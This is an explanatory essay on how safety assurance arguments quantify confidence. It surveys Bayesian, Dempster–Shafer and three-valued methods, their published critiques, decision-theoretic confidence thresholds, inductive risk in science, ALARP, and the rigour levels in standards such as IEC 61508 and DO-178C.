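The figures don't mean the same thing in every row. For separate parts, 90 per cent is confidence about one part of the problem, while for diverse support it is confidence in the whole claim. For subclaims that build on one another, the calculation replaces the second and third figures with 89 and 95 per cent, because each subclaim is more likely to be true if the earlier ones are. A builder could still choose a row because it gives a better result, so an outside reviewer should check the reason for the choice as carefully as the numbers.

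The choice is easy when one event has to follow another. Bloomfield and Rushby take an example from a study of safety cases for AI. The claim is that a developer will take a dangerous AI function out of service within a week. Someone has to detect a new kind of cyber attack within a day, revise the safety case within five more days and then take the system offline within a day. The study's estimates of the chances of completing these steps in time were 48, 81 and 56 per cent. Each later estimate assumes that the earlier steps succeeded, so multiplying the three is exact and gives about 22 per cent.

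When the relationships are more complicated, assessors can draw a Bayesian belief network, a diagram of uncertain quantities and the links between them, with a table of probabilities for each quantity. For example, a mistake in a specification can affect both the software and the test oracle, the standard testers use to decide whether an output is correct. The software may then pass its tests because both contain the same mistake. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, the chance that an incorrect system passes falls by more than half when the specification is required to be easy to test. They say they made up the probabilities, and argue that such a model is useful mainly because it forces people to think about how things depend on one another. An assurance argument doesn't record these links, so software can't produce the network from it.

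### Recording what nobody knows

A confidence of 50 per cent can mean that the evidence is evenly balanced or that there isn't any. Dempster–Shafer theory separates these cases by letting assessors leave some of their belief uncommitted. Suppose an assessor assigns 0.7 to "the sensors are accurate", 0.1 to "the sensors are inaccurate" and 0.2 to neither. Her belief in the claim is 0.7, and its plausibility is 0.9, which is one minus her belief that it is false. Subjective logic, a related system, records belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to one, along with a starting probability to use where there is no evidence. In its usual form, eight successful checks and no failures give a belief of 8/10 and an uncertainty of 2/10, while 98 successes and no failures reduce the uncertainty to 2/100.

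*Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (Herd, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) uses subjective logic to turn a whole argument diagram into a calculation. The method gives each claim, assumption and piece of evidence an opinion, and each link a rule for combining opinions. The rule depends on whether all the subclaims are needed, one of several alternatives is enough, or several sources support the same claim. For every supporting link, assessors must also state how far they would believe the conclusion if the premise were true and if it were false.

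Doubt about the links in an argument lowers confidence in the main claim even when the evidence is perfect. In a worked example, Herd and colleagues give each link a belief of 0.95 and an uncertainty of 0.05 when its premise is true. With perfect evidence and a fully trusted assumption, belief in the main claim is 0.86 and uncertainty is 0.14. With more realistic evidence, where belief in the three items is 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, belief in the main claim is 0.74, disbelief is 0.05 and uncertainty is 0.21. Most of the remaining doubt comes from missing knowledge, so a manager may gain more from further study than from redesigning the system.

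The main weakness is that several rules assume the evidence comes from independent sources. Herd and colleagues acknowledge that this is often untrue, for example when several measurements of an AI model use the same dataset. They also chose the opinions in their example for illustration, so the example shows how the calculation works, not that the answers are right.

Bloomfield and Rushby think these theories are better suited to weighing evidence than to assessing the reasoning built on it. Researchers have proposed many rules for combining beliefs, and Bloomfield and Rushby think most applications try to judge an argument's logic, the objections to it and its strength all at once.

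### Do the calculations give sensible answers?

NASA's Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, examined twelve methods. Five used Bayesian networks, six used Dempster–Shafer theory or a relative of it, and one used weighted averages. They tried to repeat each method's published example, then changed the inputs to see whether the results still made sense. Nine methods gave implausible results. Of the other three, two had no example they could repeat, and one had an example unsuited to this kind of test.

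One of Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples concerns a system with 21 hazards. Mathematical checks of the software support the claim that engineers have eliminated 20 of them, and other analysis and testing support the same claim about the last. A method based on Dempster–Shafer theory gives the main safety claim a belief of 0.80. They then changed the evidence about one hazard from mostly favourable to strongly unfavourable, with a belief of 0.05 and a disbelief of 0.90. Belief in the main claim fell only to 0.77, and the method still rated the argument as acceptable, because the good evidence about the other hazards outweighed the evidence of a problem that could kill someone.

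Describing 19 of the well-controlled hazards as a single hazard reduced belief in the main claim from 0.77 to 0.08, although neither the system nor what anyone knew about it had changed. Under this method, an engineer could therefore make a failing safety case pass by splitting well-controlled hazards into smaller ones.

Bloomfield and Rushby reply that the first problem can't arise in Assurance 2.0. Assessors would not accept the claim about the badly supported hazard as true, so the argument would fail the logic check and nobody would calculate a number until the engineers had fixed it.

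Dividing a claim into more subclaims can change the average confidence in them. For example, two subclaims at 95 and 50 per cent have an average of 72.5 per cent, but if someone splits the stronger one into ten parts, each at 95 per cent, the average rises to 90.9. Bloomfield and Rushby call this contrived, because subclaims should follow natural divisions and a tenth of a test campaign would justify less confidence than the whole. A simpler solution is to make the ten parts share the original subclaim's weight, which keeps the average at 72.5 per cent however many parts there are. Graydon and Holloway found that the published examples gave hazards equal weights and that the papers offered no other guidance on choosing weights.

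In another counterexample, a method based on Bayesian networks gave 89 per cent confidence that a system was safe when assessors were 85 per cent confident that the list of hazards was complete. It still gave 86 per cent when their confidence in the list was only 0.1 per cent. Bloomfield and Rushby get much more sensible results by treating the completeness of the list as a side claim and multiplying confidence in the subclaims by confidence in the side claim. If confidence in the subclaims is 90 per cent, the result is 76.5 per cent when confidence in the list is 85 per cent, and almost zero when it is 0.1 per cent.

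The reply deals well with extreme cases, but the outcome now depends heavily on a yes-or-no judgement about each subclaim. If one assessor accepts a subclaim at 80 per cent and another rejects it, the first will calculate a confidence for the main claim and the second will send the case back. Averaging can still hide a moderately weak subclaim among many strong ones.

Graydon and Holloway also looked for evidence that the methods work when ordinary safety engineers use them, and found very little. In one experiment, 31 master's students judged arguments on a five-point scale, and the method's answers typically differed from theirs by 0.7 to 1.1 points. When the students judged the same argument twice, their own answers differed by almost as much. But the experimenters had used the same data to set up the method and to test it. In a survey about another method, 13 of 21 safety experts agreed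 that it would make assessments more accurate, but the survey measured only their expectations. Graydon and Holloway suggest testing whether different people get similar results, whether different acceptable arguments for the same system give similar results, and whether systems with higher scores have fewer accidents. Bloomfield and Rushby support their own method with worked examples, so it still needs tests of this kind.

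The effort these methods require is another obstacle. One method that Graydon and Holloway examined needs nine probabilities for every step of reasoning, and a full argument could have thousands of steps. Diemert and Weber (2026), in *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases*, estimated how the effort required by three methods grows with the size of the argument. Certus required the most complex decisions in the worst case, but on average it took less effort than the methods based on Bayesian networks or Dempster–Shafer theory.

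### True, false or uncertain

Hafver and colleagues use three values, true, false and uncertain, instead of numbers, and pass them up through the argument. If a conclusion needs several subclaims, it is false when any of them is false, and uncertain when none is false but at least one is uncertain.

Their main addition is a rule about justifications, which play the role of side claims. If the justification for a step is true, the conclusion takes the value of the subclaims. Otherwise it is uncertain:

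| Subclaims | Justification is true | Justification is false or uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| True | True | Uncertain |
| False | False | Uncertain |
| Uncertain | Uncertain | Uncertain |

Hafver and colleagues treat the justification differently from the subclaims, although ordinary logic would often treat both as conditions that have to hold. They do this because a bad justification only prevents people from drawing the conclusion from these subclaims, and doesn't make the conclusion false.

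This rule produces the result for Hafver and colleagues' crack-detection tool. The main claim is that the tool finds cracks as well as an expert who inspects the structure up close. Nobody has tested this directly, so the argument substitutes the claim that the tool matches experts looking at the same photographs. Hafver and colleagues mark this substitute claim as true.

The substitution is justified only if experts perform the same on photographs as they would in person. Hafver and colleagues accept that the test photographs resemble those from real inspections, but they aren't convinced that experts would miss as many cracks in person. That doubt about the justification carries over to the main claim, despite the good test results. The main claim would also be uncertain if the tool had done worse than the experts on the photographs, because it might still match them on a real structure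 if dirt and awkward angles made cracks harder to find in person. More tests on photographs can't resolve the doubt, but a trial in which experts inspect the same structures in person and from photographs could.

The method is good at showing where an argument breaks down. However, it doesn't rank the doubts that remain, so a manager facing ten uncertain claims can't tell which to investigate first. Hafver and colleagues reply that nobody should accept an argument with any remaining uncertainty, so engineers should keep refining it. They mention that they could rank doubts by converting the rule into probabilities:

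P(conclusion) = P(subclaims) × P(justification) + 0.5 × [1 − P(justification)]

The 0.5 represents complete ignorance when the justification fails. If the probability is 0.95 for the crack tool's test result and 0.60 for the justification, the formula gives the conclusion a probability of 0.77, whereas Bloomfield and Rushby's multiplication gives 0.57. Hafver and colleagues advise against using the formula because it suggests more precision than the knowledge supports.

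The three-valued method has not yet been tested on real cases, and it also doesn't account for how small doubts add up. If 99 per cent confidence is enough to call a subclaim true, the method counts all 20 of the shutdown system's subclaims as true, and so the main claim as well, even though the chance that at least one subclaim is false may be as high as 20 per cent. The logic check in Assurance 2.0 has the same limitation. Bloomfield and Rushby still recommend adding up the doubts as an occasional extra check, because low overall confidence can show where an argument needs further investigation.

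### Keeping the system's behaviour out of the argument

All these methods deal with doubt about whether claims are true. The system's behaviour is also uncertain. For example, a sensor may or may not work on a particular day. In *A modular risk concept for complex systems*, McGeorge and Glomsrud (2025) argue that engineers should calculate this kind of uncertainty in a model of the system and keep it out of the argument. Both work at DNV, and McGeorge helped to develop the three-valued method.

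They developed their approach while working on a self-navigating ferry. They had tried to build a single assurance case for safe navigation, but it needed too many claims and connections between them, and some of the companies involved didn't want to share their details. So they divided the case into modules, each built around a guarantee and the assumptions it depends on. For example, one component is guaranteed to predict where obstacles will be, and the guarantee for the route-planning component rests on the assumption that it receives those predictions.

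The ferry must also be guaranteed to keep a safe distance from other vessels. That distance varies with how well the components work and how they affect one another, so the guarantee has to state its uncertainty, which engineers can work out by simulating the whole ferry. The argument then separately covers whether people can rely on the guarantee and its stated uncertainty.

Engineers can get misleading results if they mix up the model of a system with the argument about its safety. Suppose the shutdown system has two pressure sensors, either of which can trigger a shutdown, and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of failing on a demand. One working sensor is enough, so a model of the system gives a 0.01 per cent chance that both sensors fail when needed. But if the engineers enter "sensor A works" and "sensor B works" in the argument as two necessary subclaims at 99 per cent each,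 they get a confidence of only 98 per cent. Adding the second sensor lowers the calculated confidence even though it makes the plant safer.

Bloomfield and Rushby partly agree with McGeorge and Glomsrud. When the main claim includes a probability, such as one failure in 1,000 demands, Bloomfield and Rushby put the calculation inside the claims and do it with established theories. But they also allow a separate figure for confidence in the argument. McGeorge and Glomsrud reject this figure because they know of no objective way to choose it.

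A separate figure lets engineers estimate how much risk comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong. Bloomfield and Rushby give the formula:

risk = P(argument correct) × risk if correct + P(argument wrong) × risk if wrong

Suppose the engineers are 95 per cent confident in the argument for the shutdown system. If the argument is correct, the system fails once in 1,000 demands. If it is wrong, they guess that the system fails once in 50. The average probability of failure per demand, weighted by their confidence, is then 0.00195, almost twice the model's figure of 0.001. If they guess one in ten instead, the average is about 0.006, or six times the model's figure. They can't use the model to decide which guess is better, because both guesses are about what happens if the model is wrong.

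## How much confidence do the stakes require?

A manager who is 97 per cent confident in a safety claim still has to decide whether that is enough. The answer depends on how much harm she would do by accepting a false claim, compared with rejecting a true one. Decision theory uses this comparison to set the level of confidence she needs. But the builder of a reactor's shutdown system and a family living nearby stand to lose different things, so they can look at the same evidence and reasonably disagree about whether to start the reactor.

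### The threshold for accepting a claim

Let c be the manager's confidence that the claim is true. Call A the loss from accepting the claim if it is false, and R the loss from rejecting it if it is true. Both are measured against the right decision, so A is how much worse things turn out because she accepted a false claim instead of rejecting it. Her expected losses are:

accepting: (1 − c) × A

rejecting: c × R

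Accepting has the lower expected loss when (1 − c) × A is less than c × R, which rearranges to:

c > A / (A + R)

| Loss from accepting a false claim, compared with rejecting a true one (A to R) | Confidence needed |
|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 9 to 1 | 90% |
| 99 to 1 | 99% |
| 999 to 1 | 99.9% |
| 9,999 to 1 | 99.99% |

In other words, the odds that the claim is true must be better than A to R. Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, gives the example of a skater wondering whether the ice on a lake will hold. If the benefit of skating equals the harm of a soaking, the skater should go ahead whenever the ice is more likely than not to hold. If falling in would probably be fatal, the skater needs to be much surer that it will hold.

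Jeffrey points out that skaters can't adjust the size of this bet, because they can't fall in only partway. Engineers can often reduce the stakes. For example, running the reactor at low pressure reduces the harm from a missed shutdown, which lowers A and therefore the confidence the manager needs before she starts.

The threshold also depends on what happens if she says no. Suppose the plant already has an old shutdown system that fails once in 100 demands, and the new one fails once in 1,000 demands if the builder's claim is true and once in 50 if it is false. If harm is proportional to missed shutdowns, A is 0.02 − 0.01 = 0.01 and R is 0.01 − 0.001 = 0.009, so the threshold is only 53 per cent. At 90 per cent confidence, the new system's average failure probability is 0.0029, less than a third of the old system's. If she had that confidence but insisted on 99 per cent, she would keep the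 more dangerous system. If the alternative were to leave the reactor off, she would be weighing lost production against a possible explosion, and might need far more than 99 per cent.

### Whose losses count?

People need different levels of confidence partly because, as Haugen points out, they face different risks from being wrong. Suppose the builder would lose 20 units in lawsuits and damaged reputation if the shutdown system proved unsafe, and 5 units if the plant rejected a safe one. A family next door would lose 100 units in an explosion and would gain almost nothing from the plant.

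| Whose losses | A | R | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Builder | 20 | 5 | 80% |
| One family | 100 | 0.1 | 99.9% |
| Builder and one family | 120 | 5.1 | 95.9% |
| Builder and ten families | 1,020 | 6 | 99.4% |

In the earlier pass/fail example, a pass raised confidence from 90 to 97.7 per cent. On these figures, the builder should accept the system after a pass and the family should object, even if they agree completely about the evidence, so discussing the test results further wouldn't resolve their disagreement.

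If the builder's threshold governed, the builder could risk other people's lives for its own profit. But the most cautious person's threshold would be too strict. Someone who gains nothing from the system has an R of zero and a threshold of 100 per cent, so a single bystander could veto every new machine, including one that would make other people safer.

Adding up everyone's losses avoids both extremes and gives more weight to harm that affects more people. A pass justifies accepting the system if one family lives nearby, but not if ten do. However, a large enough profit could then outweigh the deaths of a few neighbours who receive none of it. Making the builder liable for the neighbours' losses would bring its threshold close to the combined one, but a company can go bankrupt, and money can't compensate people who have died.

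Regulators often decide how much confidence is enough. Haugen says governments use laws and standards to represent those nobody can consult directly, such as children, future generations and the natural environment. This is a good reason to give a regulator the final say over risks to bystanders. But regulators have interests too. The public may blame them for an explosion and never hear about a useful system they blocked, which would push them to require too much confidence. Haugen wants the assurance effort to document trade-offs between competing goals, so outsiders could at least see whose losses the regulator counted.

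### How doubt weakens a numerical claim

The threshold formula treats a claim as either true or false, so it doesn't account for how far a system falls short. A shutdown system that misses its target of one failure in 1,000 demands might fail once in 900 demands or every time, and the second is far more dangerous for the people nearby.

Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *Confidence*, calculated how much harm the doubt could do. Suppose an assessor has doubt x about the claim that the probability of failure on demand is at most p, and won't commit to anything more. In the worst case, the system fails with probability exactly p if the claim is true, and on every demand if it is false. The chance of failure on a randomly selected demand is then:

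(1 − x) × p + x × 1 = x + p − xp

Engineers sometimes try to guarantee a modest claim by gathering evidence for a stronger one, but this requires very high confidence in the stronger claim. To guarantee at most one failure in 1,000 demands from evidence that a system fails at most once in 10,000, the assessor needs 99.91 per cent confidence in the stronger claim, because the formula gives 0.001 when p is 0.0001 and x is about 0.0009. With 99 per cent confidence, the formula guarantees only a failure rate no worse than about one in 99 demands, ten times worse than the plant needs.

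The result is pessimistic because it assumes the worst on both sides. A system that meets its limit will often do better than the limit, and one that misses it is very unlikely to fail every time. Bloomfield and colleagues mention a milder version in which the assessor is sure that the claim isn't wrong by more than a factor of 100. A false claim of one in 10,000 would then mean at most one failure in 100 demands, with a large effect on the guarantee:

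| Confidence in "at most 1 in 10,000" | Guaranteed limit if a false claim could mean certain failure | Guaranteed limit if a false claim means at most 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 in 10 | 1 in 920 |
| 99% | 1 in 99 | 1 in 5,000 |
| 99.9% | 1 in 909 | 1 in 9,100 |
| 99.99% | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 9,900 |

Bloomfield and colleagues warn that such a limit on the error is harder to defend. Without one, the doubt must be smaller than the failure probability engineers want to guarantee. To guarantee at most one failure in 100,000 demands, an assessor would need more than 99.999 per cent confidence. Bloomfield and colleagues think experts are unlikely to express so much confidence, and that nobody would believe them if they did.

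A little testing greatly reduces the worst-case chance of failure, because a single success rules out a system that always fails. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, start with 99 per cent confidence that a system's failure probability is at most 0.0005. Before any tests, the worst-case chance of failure on a demand is 0.0105. It falls to 0.0030 after one successful demand, 0.00085 after ten and 0.00057 after fifty. Further testing can never bring it below 0.0005 unless the assessor also assigns some probability to the system being free of faults.

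Doubt raises the average failure probability even without worst-case assumptions. Bloomfield and colleagues model an assessor who thinks the most likely failure probability is 0.003 but is only about 67 per cent confident that it is below 0.01. If her beliefs follow a log-normal distribution, which has a long tail towards high values, her average is about 0.01. They found the same effect in an experiment with twelve safety experts. Three gave the system a very high failure rate. The others were about 90 per cent confident that it failed less than once in 100 demands, yet their beliefs also averaged about one in 100. The experiment makes the skewed distribution plausible, but it is too small to show how experts behave in general.

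When British regulators licensed the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in the early 1990s, the original requirement was that its software-based protection system should fail at most once in 10,000 demands, but experts couldn't agree that the evidence supported this with enough confidence. A review of the whole plant then found that one failure in 1,000 demands would be enough, partly because the engineers could make a stronger claim for a simpler hardware backup.

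According to Bishop and colleagues, people seem to have reasoned at one stage that if they were reasonably confident in a claim of one in 10,000, they could safely treat one in 1,000 as true. It wasn't clear how confident the assessors were or how confident the regulator needed them to be. Extensive testing later supported the one-in-1,000 claim with high confidence, so the licensing decision looks sound in hindsight, but the regulators didn't have those results when they made it.

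### When is more evidence worth its cost?

Evidence is useful for a decision only if it could change that decision. In the pass/fail example, a pass has probability 0.875, and a failure would lower confidence from 90 to 36 per cent. If A is 100 and R is 5, the threshold is 95.2 per cent.

Without the test, the manager should reject the system. Her expected loss is 0.90 × 5 = 4.5, whereas accepting it would give 0.10 × 100 = 10. With the test, she accepts after a pass and rejects after a failure. Using unrounded confidences, her expected loss is:

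(0.875 × 0.02286 × 100) + (0.125 × 0.36 × 5) = 2 + 0.225 = 2.225

The test reduces her expected loss by 2.275, so she should pay up to that amount for it. Its value changes with the stakes. Here R stays at 5:

| A | Confidence needed | Decision without the test | Decision after a pass | Decision after a failure | Most the test is worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 29% | Accept | Accept | Accept | 0 |
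| 45 | 90% | Either | Accept | Reject | 3.375 |
| 100 | 95.2% | Reject | Accept | Reject | 2.275 |
| 10,000 | 99.95% | Reject | Reject | Reject | 0 |

The test is worth most when the decision is evenly balanced. When A is 2, the manager would accept the system even if it failed the test, and when A is 10,000, she would reject it even if it passed. On its own, the test is worth nothing to her in either case because it wouldn't change her decision, even though the stakes are much higher in the second.

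At those stakes she needs a test that better distinguishes safe systems from unsafe ones. The odds that the system is safe have to rise from 9 to 1 to more than 2,000 to 1, so a pass has to be at least 222 times as likely for a safe system as for an unsafe one. If safe systems still pass 95 per cent of the time, unsafe ones must pass less than about 0.43 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent in the original test.

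Several tests together can also change a decision that no single test would change. Four independent passes would raise confidence to 99.98 per cent, which is enough to accept the system. If the manager accepts it only when it passes all four tests, her expected loss falls from 4.5 to about 2.43, so the set is worth up to 2.07. A team that judged each test by its immediate effect on the decision would never run the first one. Four similar simulations would be worth less because their results would not be independent.

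No evidence can be worth more than the expected loss that remains. After a pass with A at 100, that loss is about 2.29, so even a perfect further test wouldn't be worth 3. The manager should stop testing when no affordable test, or combination of tests, would reduce her expected loss by more than it costs. Bloomfield and Rushby make the general point that engineers can keep reducing uncertainty at increasing cost but never eliminate it, so someone has to set a threshold that balances confidence against cost. They observe that people often strike this balance informally and may not state it.

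Haugen notes that the case for reducing uncertainty may be less obvious when rejecting a true claim would have serious consequences than when accepting a false one would be dangerous. The calculation supports him. If A rises to 1,000 and R to 50, the threshold stays at 95.2 per cent, but the same test is worth ten times as much because both kinds of mistake have become more serious.

These sums leave out some benefits. A failed test may show the engineers which fault to repair, and their findings could help other plants with similar equipment.

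### Should assessors set the threshold?

Choosing a confidence threshold for a safety claim takes a value judgement, because test results can't establish how bad an explosion would be. Philosophers call the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk", and they disagree about whether scientists can leave such value judgements to others.

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argues that scientists can't avoid value judgments in their work. They accept and reject hypotheses, but evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so they have to decide when it is strong enough. That decision depends on how serious a mistake would be. We would want much more evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner also wonders how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists needed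 to be that the first atomic explosion wouldn't start an uncontrollable chain reaction.

Rudner's argument applies to conventional standards too. According to a statistics textbook he quotes, the usual significance levels, such as 5 per cent, became established without rigid theoretical justification. An engineer who adopts one of these levels because everyone else does is still choosing how much risk of error to accept.

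Jeffrey replied that scientists shouldn't accept or reject hypotheses at all. Suppose a laboratory tests a batch of polio vaccine for live virus. A doctor wants to give the vaccine to children, and a vet wants to give it to pet monkeys. The same evidence might be strong enough for the monkeys but not for the children, so the laboratory can't announce a single verdict that suits both. If it applied the doctor's standard to everyone, the vet would reject vaccine that was good enough for the monkeys. Jeffrey thought the laboratory should report the probability that the batch is safe and let the doctor and the vet each decide.

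This fits assurance well, since several people may use the same assurance case. A builder uses it to decide whether to sell a system, an insurer to set a price, and a regulator to decide whether to grant a licence. If the assessor reports only "acceptable", none of them can tell whose losses she had in mind.

Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.98 has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 0.98, and has therefore made a value judgement. Jeffrey answered that scientists needn't accept hypotheses about probabilities either, but he considered this one of the strongest objections to his position. He also admitted that his view required a satisfactory theory of how evidence supports hypotheses, that it would be hard to apply, and that it didn't resemble ordinary science. Physics textbooks, for example, present Maxwell's equations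 as laws, without attaching probabilities to them.

Douglas (2000), in *Inductive risk and values in science*, found value judgements at earlier stages of research as well. Her main example, which she returns to in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, is a study completed in 1978 in which researchers gave rats dioxin for two years and examined slides of their livers for tumours. Three other groups re-examined the slides over the next fourteen years and reached different conclusions about how many rats had cancer. A pathologist who calls too many doubtful slides healthy makes dioxin look safer and encourages weak regulation, while one who calls too many cancerous encourages unnecessary and expensive rules. So researchers may have to choose which error to risk when they record the data, before anyone calculates a probability.

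Douglas accepts that scientists could try to estimate the uncertainty in each judgement and carry it through to the final result. But they often don't know the error rates. Researchers who study causes of death, for example, rely on death certificates, which are unreliable for some rare cancers to an unknown degree. Scientists would also have to judge whether their estimates of uncertainty were good enough, which is itself a value judgement.

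Philosophers haven't settled this question. In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele accepts the criticisms of Rudner's original argument but defends a stronger version for people who advise governments. In *Individual values and inductive risk*, Hatchwell uses theories of rational belief to defend Jeffrey's reply.

For assurance, Jeffrey seems right about the final threshold and Douglas about the work before it. Suppose the valves must close within two seconds, and in three of 2,995 simulated surges the timer isn't precise enough to show whether they did. At 95 per cent statistical confidence, the results support a limit of one failure in 1,000 demands if the test engineer counts all three runs as successes, but only about one in 386 if she counts them as failures. She can report both figures and leave the choice to the manager. She can't do this for every small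 judgement in a long project, so she needs some idea of the stakes to decide which ones to report.

### Losses that are hard to price

The manager doesn't need to put a number on a death to make this decision. Jeffrey considers numerical values for outcomes even harder to justify than probabilities, and doesn't try to justify them, but he points out that a choice between two actions depends only on ratios between differences in value. At 97.7 per cent confidence, the odds that the system is safe are about 43 to 1, so the manager needs to judge only whether accepting an unsafe system would be more than 43 times as bad as rejecting a safe one. If she thinks it would be thousands of times as bad, she can reject the system without working out an exact figure.

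Treating a death as infinitely bad raises the confidence threshold to 100 per cent, so no amount of evidence could be enough. If keeping the old system could also kill someone, both losses are infinite and the formula gives no answer.

Some decision-makers would rather avoid the worst outcome than minimise the average loss. The statistician Abraham Wald proposed the "minimax" rule, which chooses the option with the smallest maximum risk, where risk is the expected loss in a given state of the world. It needs no prior confidence. With A at 100 and R at 5, accepting the shutdown system after a pass has a risk of 0.20 × 100 = 20 if the system is unsafe. Always rejecting it has a risk of at most 5. Of the simple rules based on this test, minimax favours rejecting the system whatever the result, although the manager's expected loss is then about twice what it would be using the test.

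Jeffrey rejects minimax as a general rule, calling it an unprofitable extreme of caution, because people who follow it act as if nature were trying to hurt them. He accepts that maximum caution is sometimes wise but says we lack an account of when. Minimax seems easiest to defend when a mistake would be irreversible, nobody has a credible estimate of its probability, and rejecting the system would do little harm. It is a poor guide when people would also die without the new system.

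### As far as reasonably practicable

British safety law requires many organisations to reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable", rather than to meet a single numerical threshold. In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), the Court of Appeal interpreted this to mean that an employer must take a precaution unless the sacrifice involved is grossly disproportionate to the risk the precaution would remove. Engineers call this principle ALARP, for "as low as reasonably practicable".

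ALARP is designed to give safety more weight than a plain comparison of costs and benefits would. Suppose A is 20 and R is 5, so the manager would accept the shutdown system without the test. The test would reduce the expected loss from accepting an unsafe system from 2 to 0.4, but would add an expected loss of 0.225 from safe systems that fail it, so its net benefit is 1.375. If the test cost 2, a manager who only minimised expected loss would skip it. Under ALARP she would probably have to run it, because 2 isn't grossly disproportionate to a reduction of 1.6.

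Bloomfield and colleagues want a companion principle, ACARP, under which engineers would make themselves "as confident as reasonably practicable" in a claim. A study group on computers in safety-critical applications discussed the idea after Sizewell B was licensed. Bloomfield and colleagues argue that building confidence is part of reducing risk, because a narrower range of plausible failure rates usually has a lower average. But checks lower the average only if they turn out well.

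The British nuclear industry hasn't formally adopted ACARP, according to Bishop and colleagues, but its 2006 safety principles require something similar. A team independent of the suppliers must check the finished software and the process used to produce it, and the test programme must be independently assessed. Any weaknesses the checks reveal in that process must be compensated for.

Neither principle can replace a threshold, because the best practicable effort may still leave too much doubt. A builder could do all that was reasonable by running every affordable test, yet reach only 97.7 per cent confidence. If the stakes require 99.95 per cent, the manager should still refuse to run the reactor at full pressure.

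## Do fixed levels of rigour match assurance effort to the stakes?

Most safety-critical industries sort systems into a few levels by how much harm a failure could do, and a standard lists the work required for each level. Few companies calculate a confidence threshold from the losses at stake, as the plant's manager could. These levels match effort to the stakes only roughly. They can set how reliable a system must be and how much work its builder must do, but they can't establish how confident anyone should be in the result.

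### How four schemes set the effort

IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems, has four safety integrity levels. For a protective system that rarely has to act, each level covers a tenfold range of failure probability:

| Safety integrity level | Probability of failure on demand |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 |
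| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 |

Analysts choose the level by comparing the risk without the system to the acceptable risk. Suppose the reactor has one dangerous surge a year, which would cause an explosion if nothing stopped it. If the acceptable limit is one explosion per 500 years, the shutdown system may fail at most once in 500 demands, which is level 2. A limit of one explosion per 5,000 years would require level 3. The level also determines who may assess the system's safety. At level 1, the assessor can be an independent person within the builder's company, but at level 4 the assessors must belong to a separate organisation.

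DO-178C is the main standard that regulators use to approve software on commercial aircraft. Its five levels depend on the worst effect that misbehaving software could have on the aircraft, as Holloway and Graydon (2018), in *Explicate ’78*, explain. Each level has a list of objectives, such as showing that the finished code complies with its requirements. Holloway, in *Making the Implicit Explicit*, counts 71 objectives at the highest level and none at the lowest. Rapita Systems' *DO-178C Guidance* also gives the number that someone independent of the developer has to verify:

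| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Objectives needing independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 33 |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 21 |
| C | Major | 62 or 63 | 8 |
| D | Minor | 26 | 5 |
| E | None | 0 | 0 |

(The two sources' counts for level C differ by one.) Rapita, which sells software-testing tools, lists a tolerable failure rate of one in a billion for level A and one in 10 million for level B. So a builder moving from B to A must meet a target a hundred times stricter but only two more objectives. The bigger change is that other people have to check more of the work.

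The Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of computer products, has seven evaluation assurance levels. At higher levels, evaluators examine more of the product (scope), look at its design and code in finer detail (depth), and use more structured and formal methods (rigour). At level 1 they mainly test whether the product's functions behave as specified, while level 7 also requires the developer to verify the design mathematically.

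Accountants offer two levels of assurance. A review of half-year accounts, for example, gives limited assurance. The accountant mostly questions managers and looks for figures that don't make sense, then reports that she found nothing to suggest the accounts are wrong. A full annual audit gives reasonable assurance, which is high but not absolute. She also tests the records, for example by asking the bank to confirm a balance, and gives a positive opinion that the accounts are fair.

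### Reliability required, effort prescribed, confidence achieved

An engineer who calls a shutdown system "level 3" could mean that it must fail less than once in 1,000 demands, that its builder must do the work listed for level 3, or that there is good reason to believe it meets the target. A standard can set the target and the work before design begins, but how much confidence the work justifies depends on how well people do it and what they find.

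The gap is clearest for software. Engineers can use records of similar components to estimate how often hardware fails at random. Software faults are systematic, so IEC 61508 prescribes techniques for avoiding and finding them. Using every technique for level 3 doesn't show that the software fails less than once in 1,000 demands.

Suppose two builders both do all the work for level 3, so their systems' certificates show the same level. Past records suggest that 90 per cent of the first builder's systems have no faults, but only 50 per cent of the second's. If each system then handles 1,000 demands without a failure, conservative Bayesian inference gives a worst-case chance of failure on the next demand that is seven times as high for the second builder's system.

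The Common Criteria has a similar limitation, because evaluators check only the security claims the developer makes. A controller could reach level 7 for the claim that only logged-in staff can change the pressure limit, yet do nothing to stop someone who logs in with a stolen password.

Aircraft regulators want DO-178C to provide confidence, but the standard barely explains how its objectives do so. Holloway therefore tried to reconstruct the missing argument. In a preliminary sorting of the 71 level A objectives, he judged that 21 directly support the claim that the software is correct, 36 give people more reason to believe that claim, and 14 provide context. For example, software can be correct even if the tests never ran some of its statements, but running them all justifies more confidence. At level D, only 8 objectives directly support correctness and 10 support confidence.

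By this count, 26 of the 45 objectives that separate level A from level D are there to increase confidence. Extra effort of this kind is sensible when the stakes are high, but the count doesn't show how much confidence these objectives add. Holloway and Graydon later completed the reconstruction and still found it hard to tell why the standard's evidence supports its conclusions.

### Do higher levels produce safer systems?

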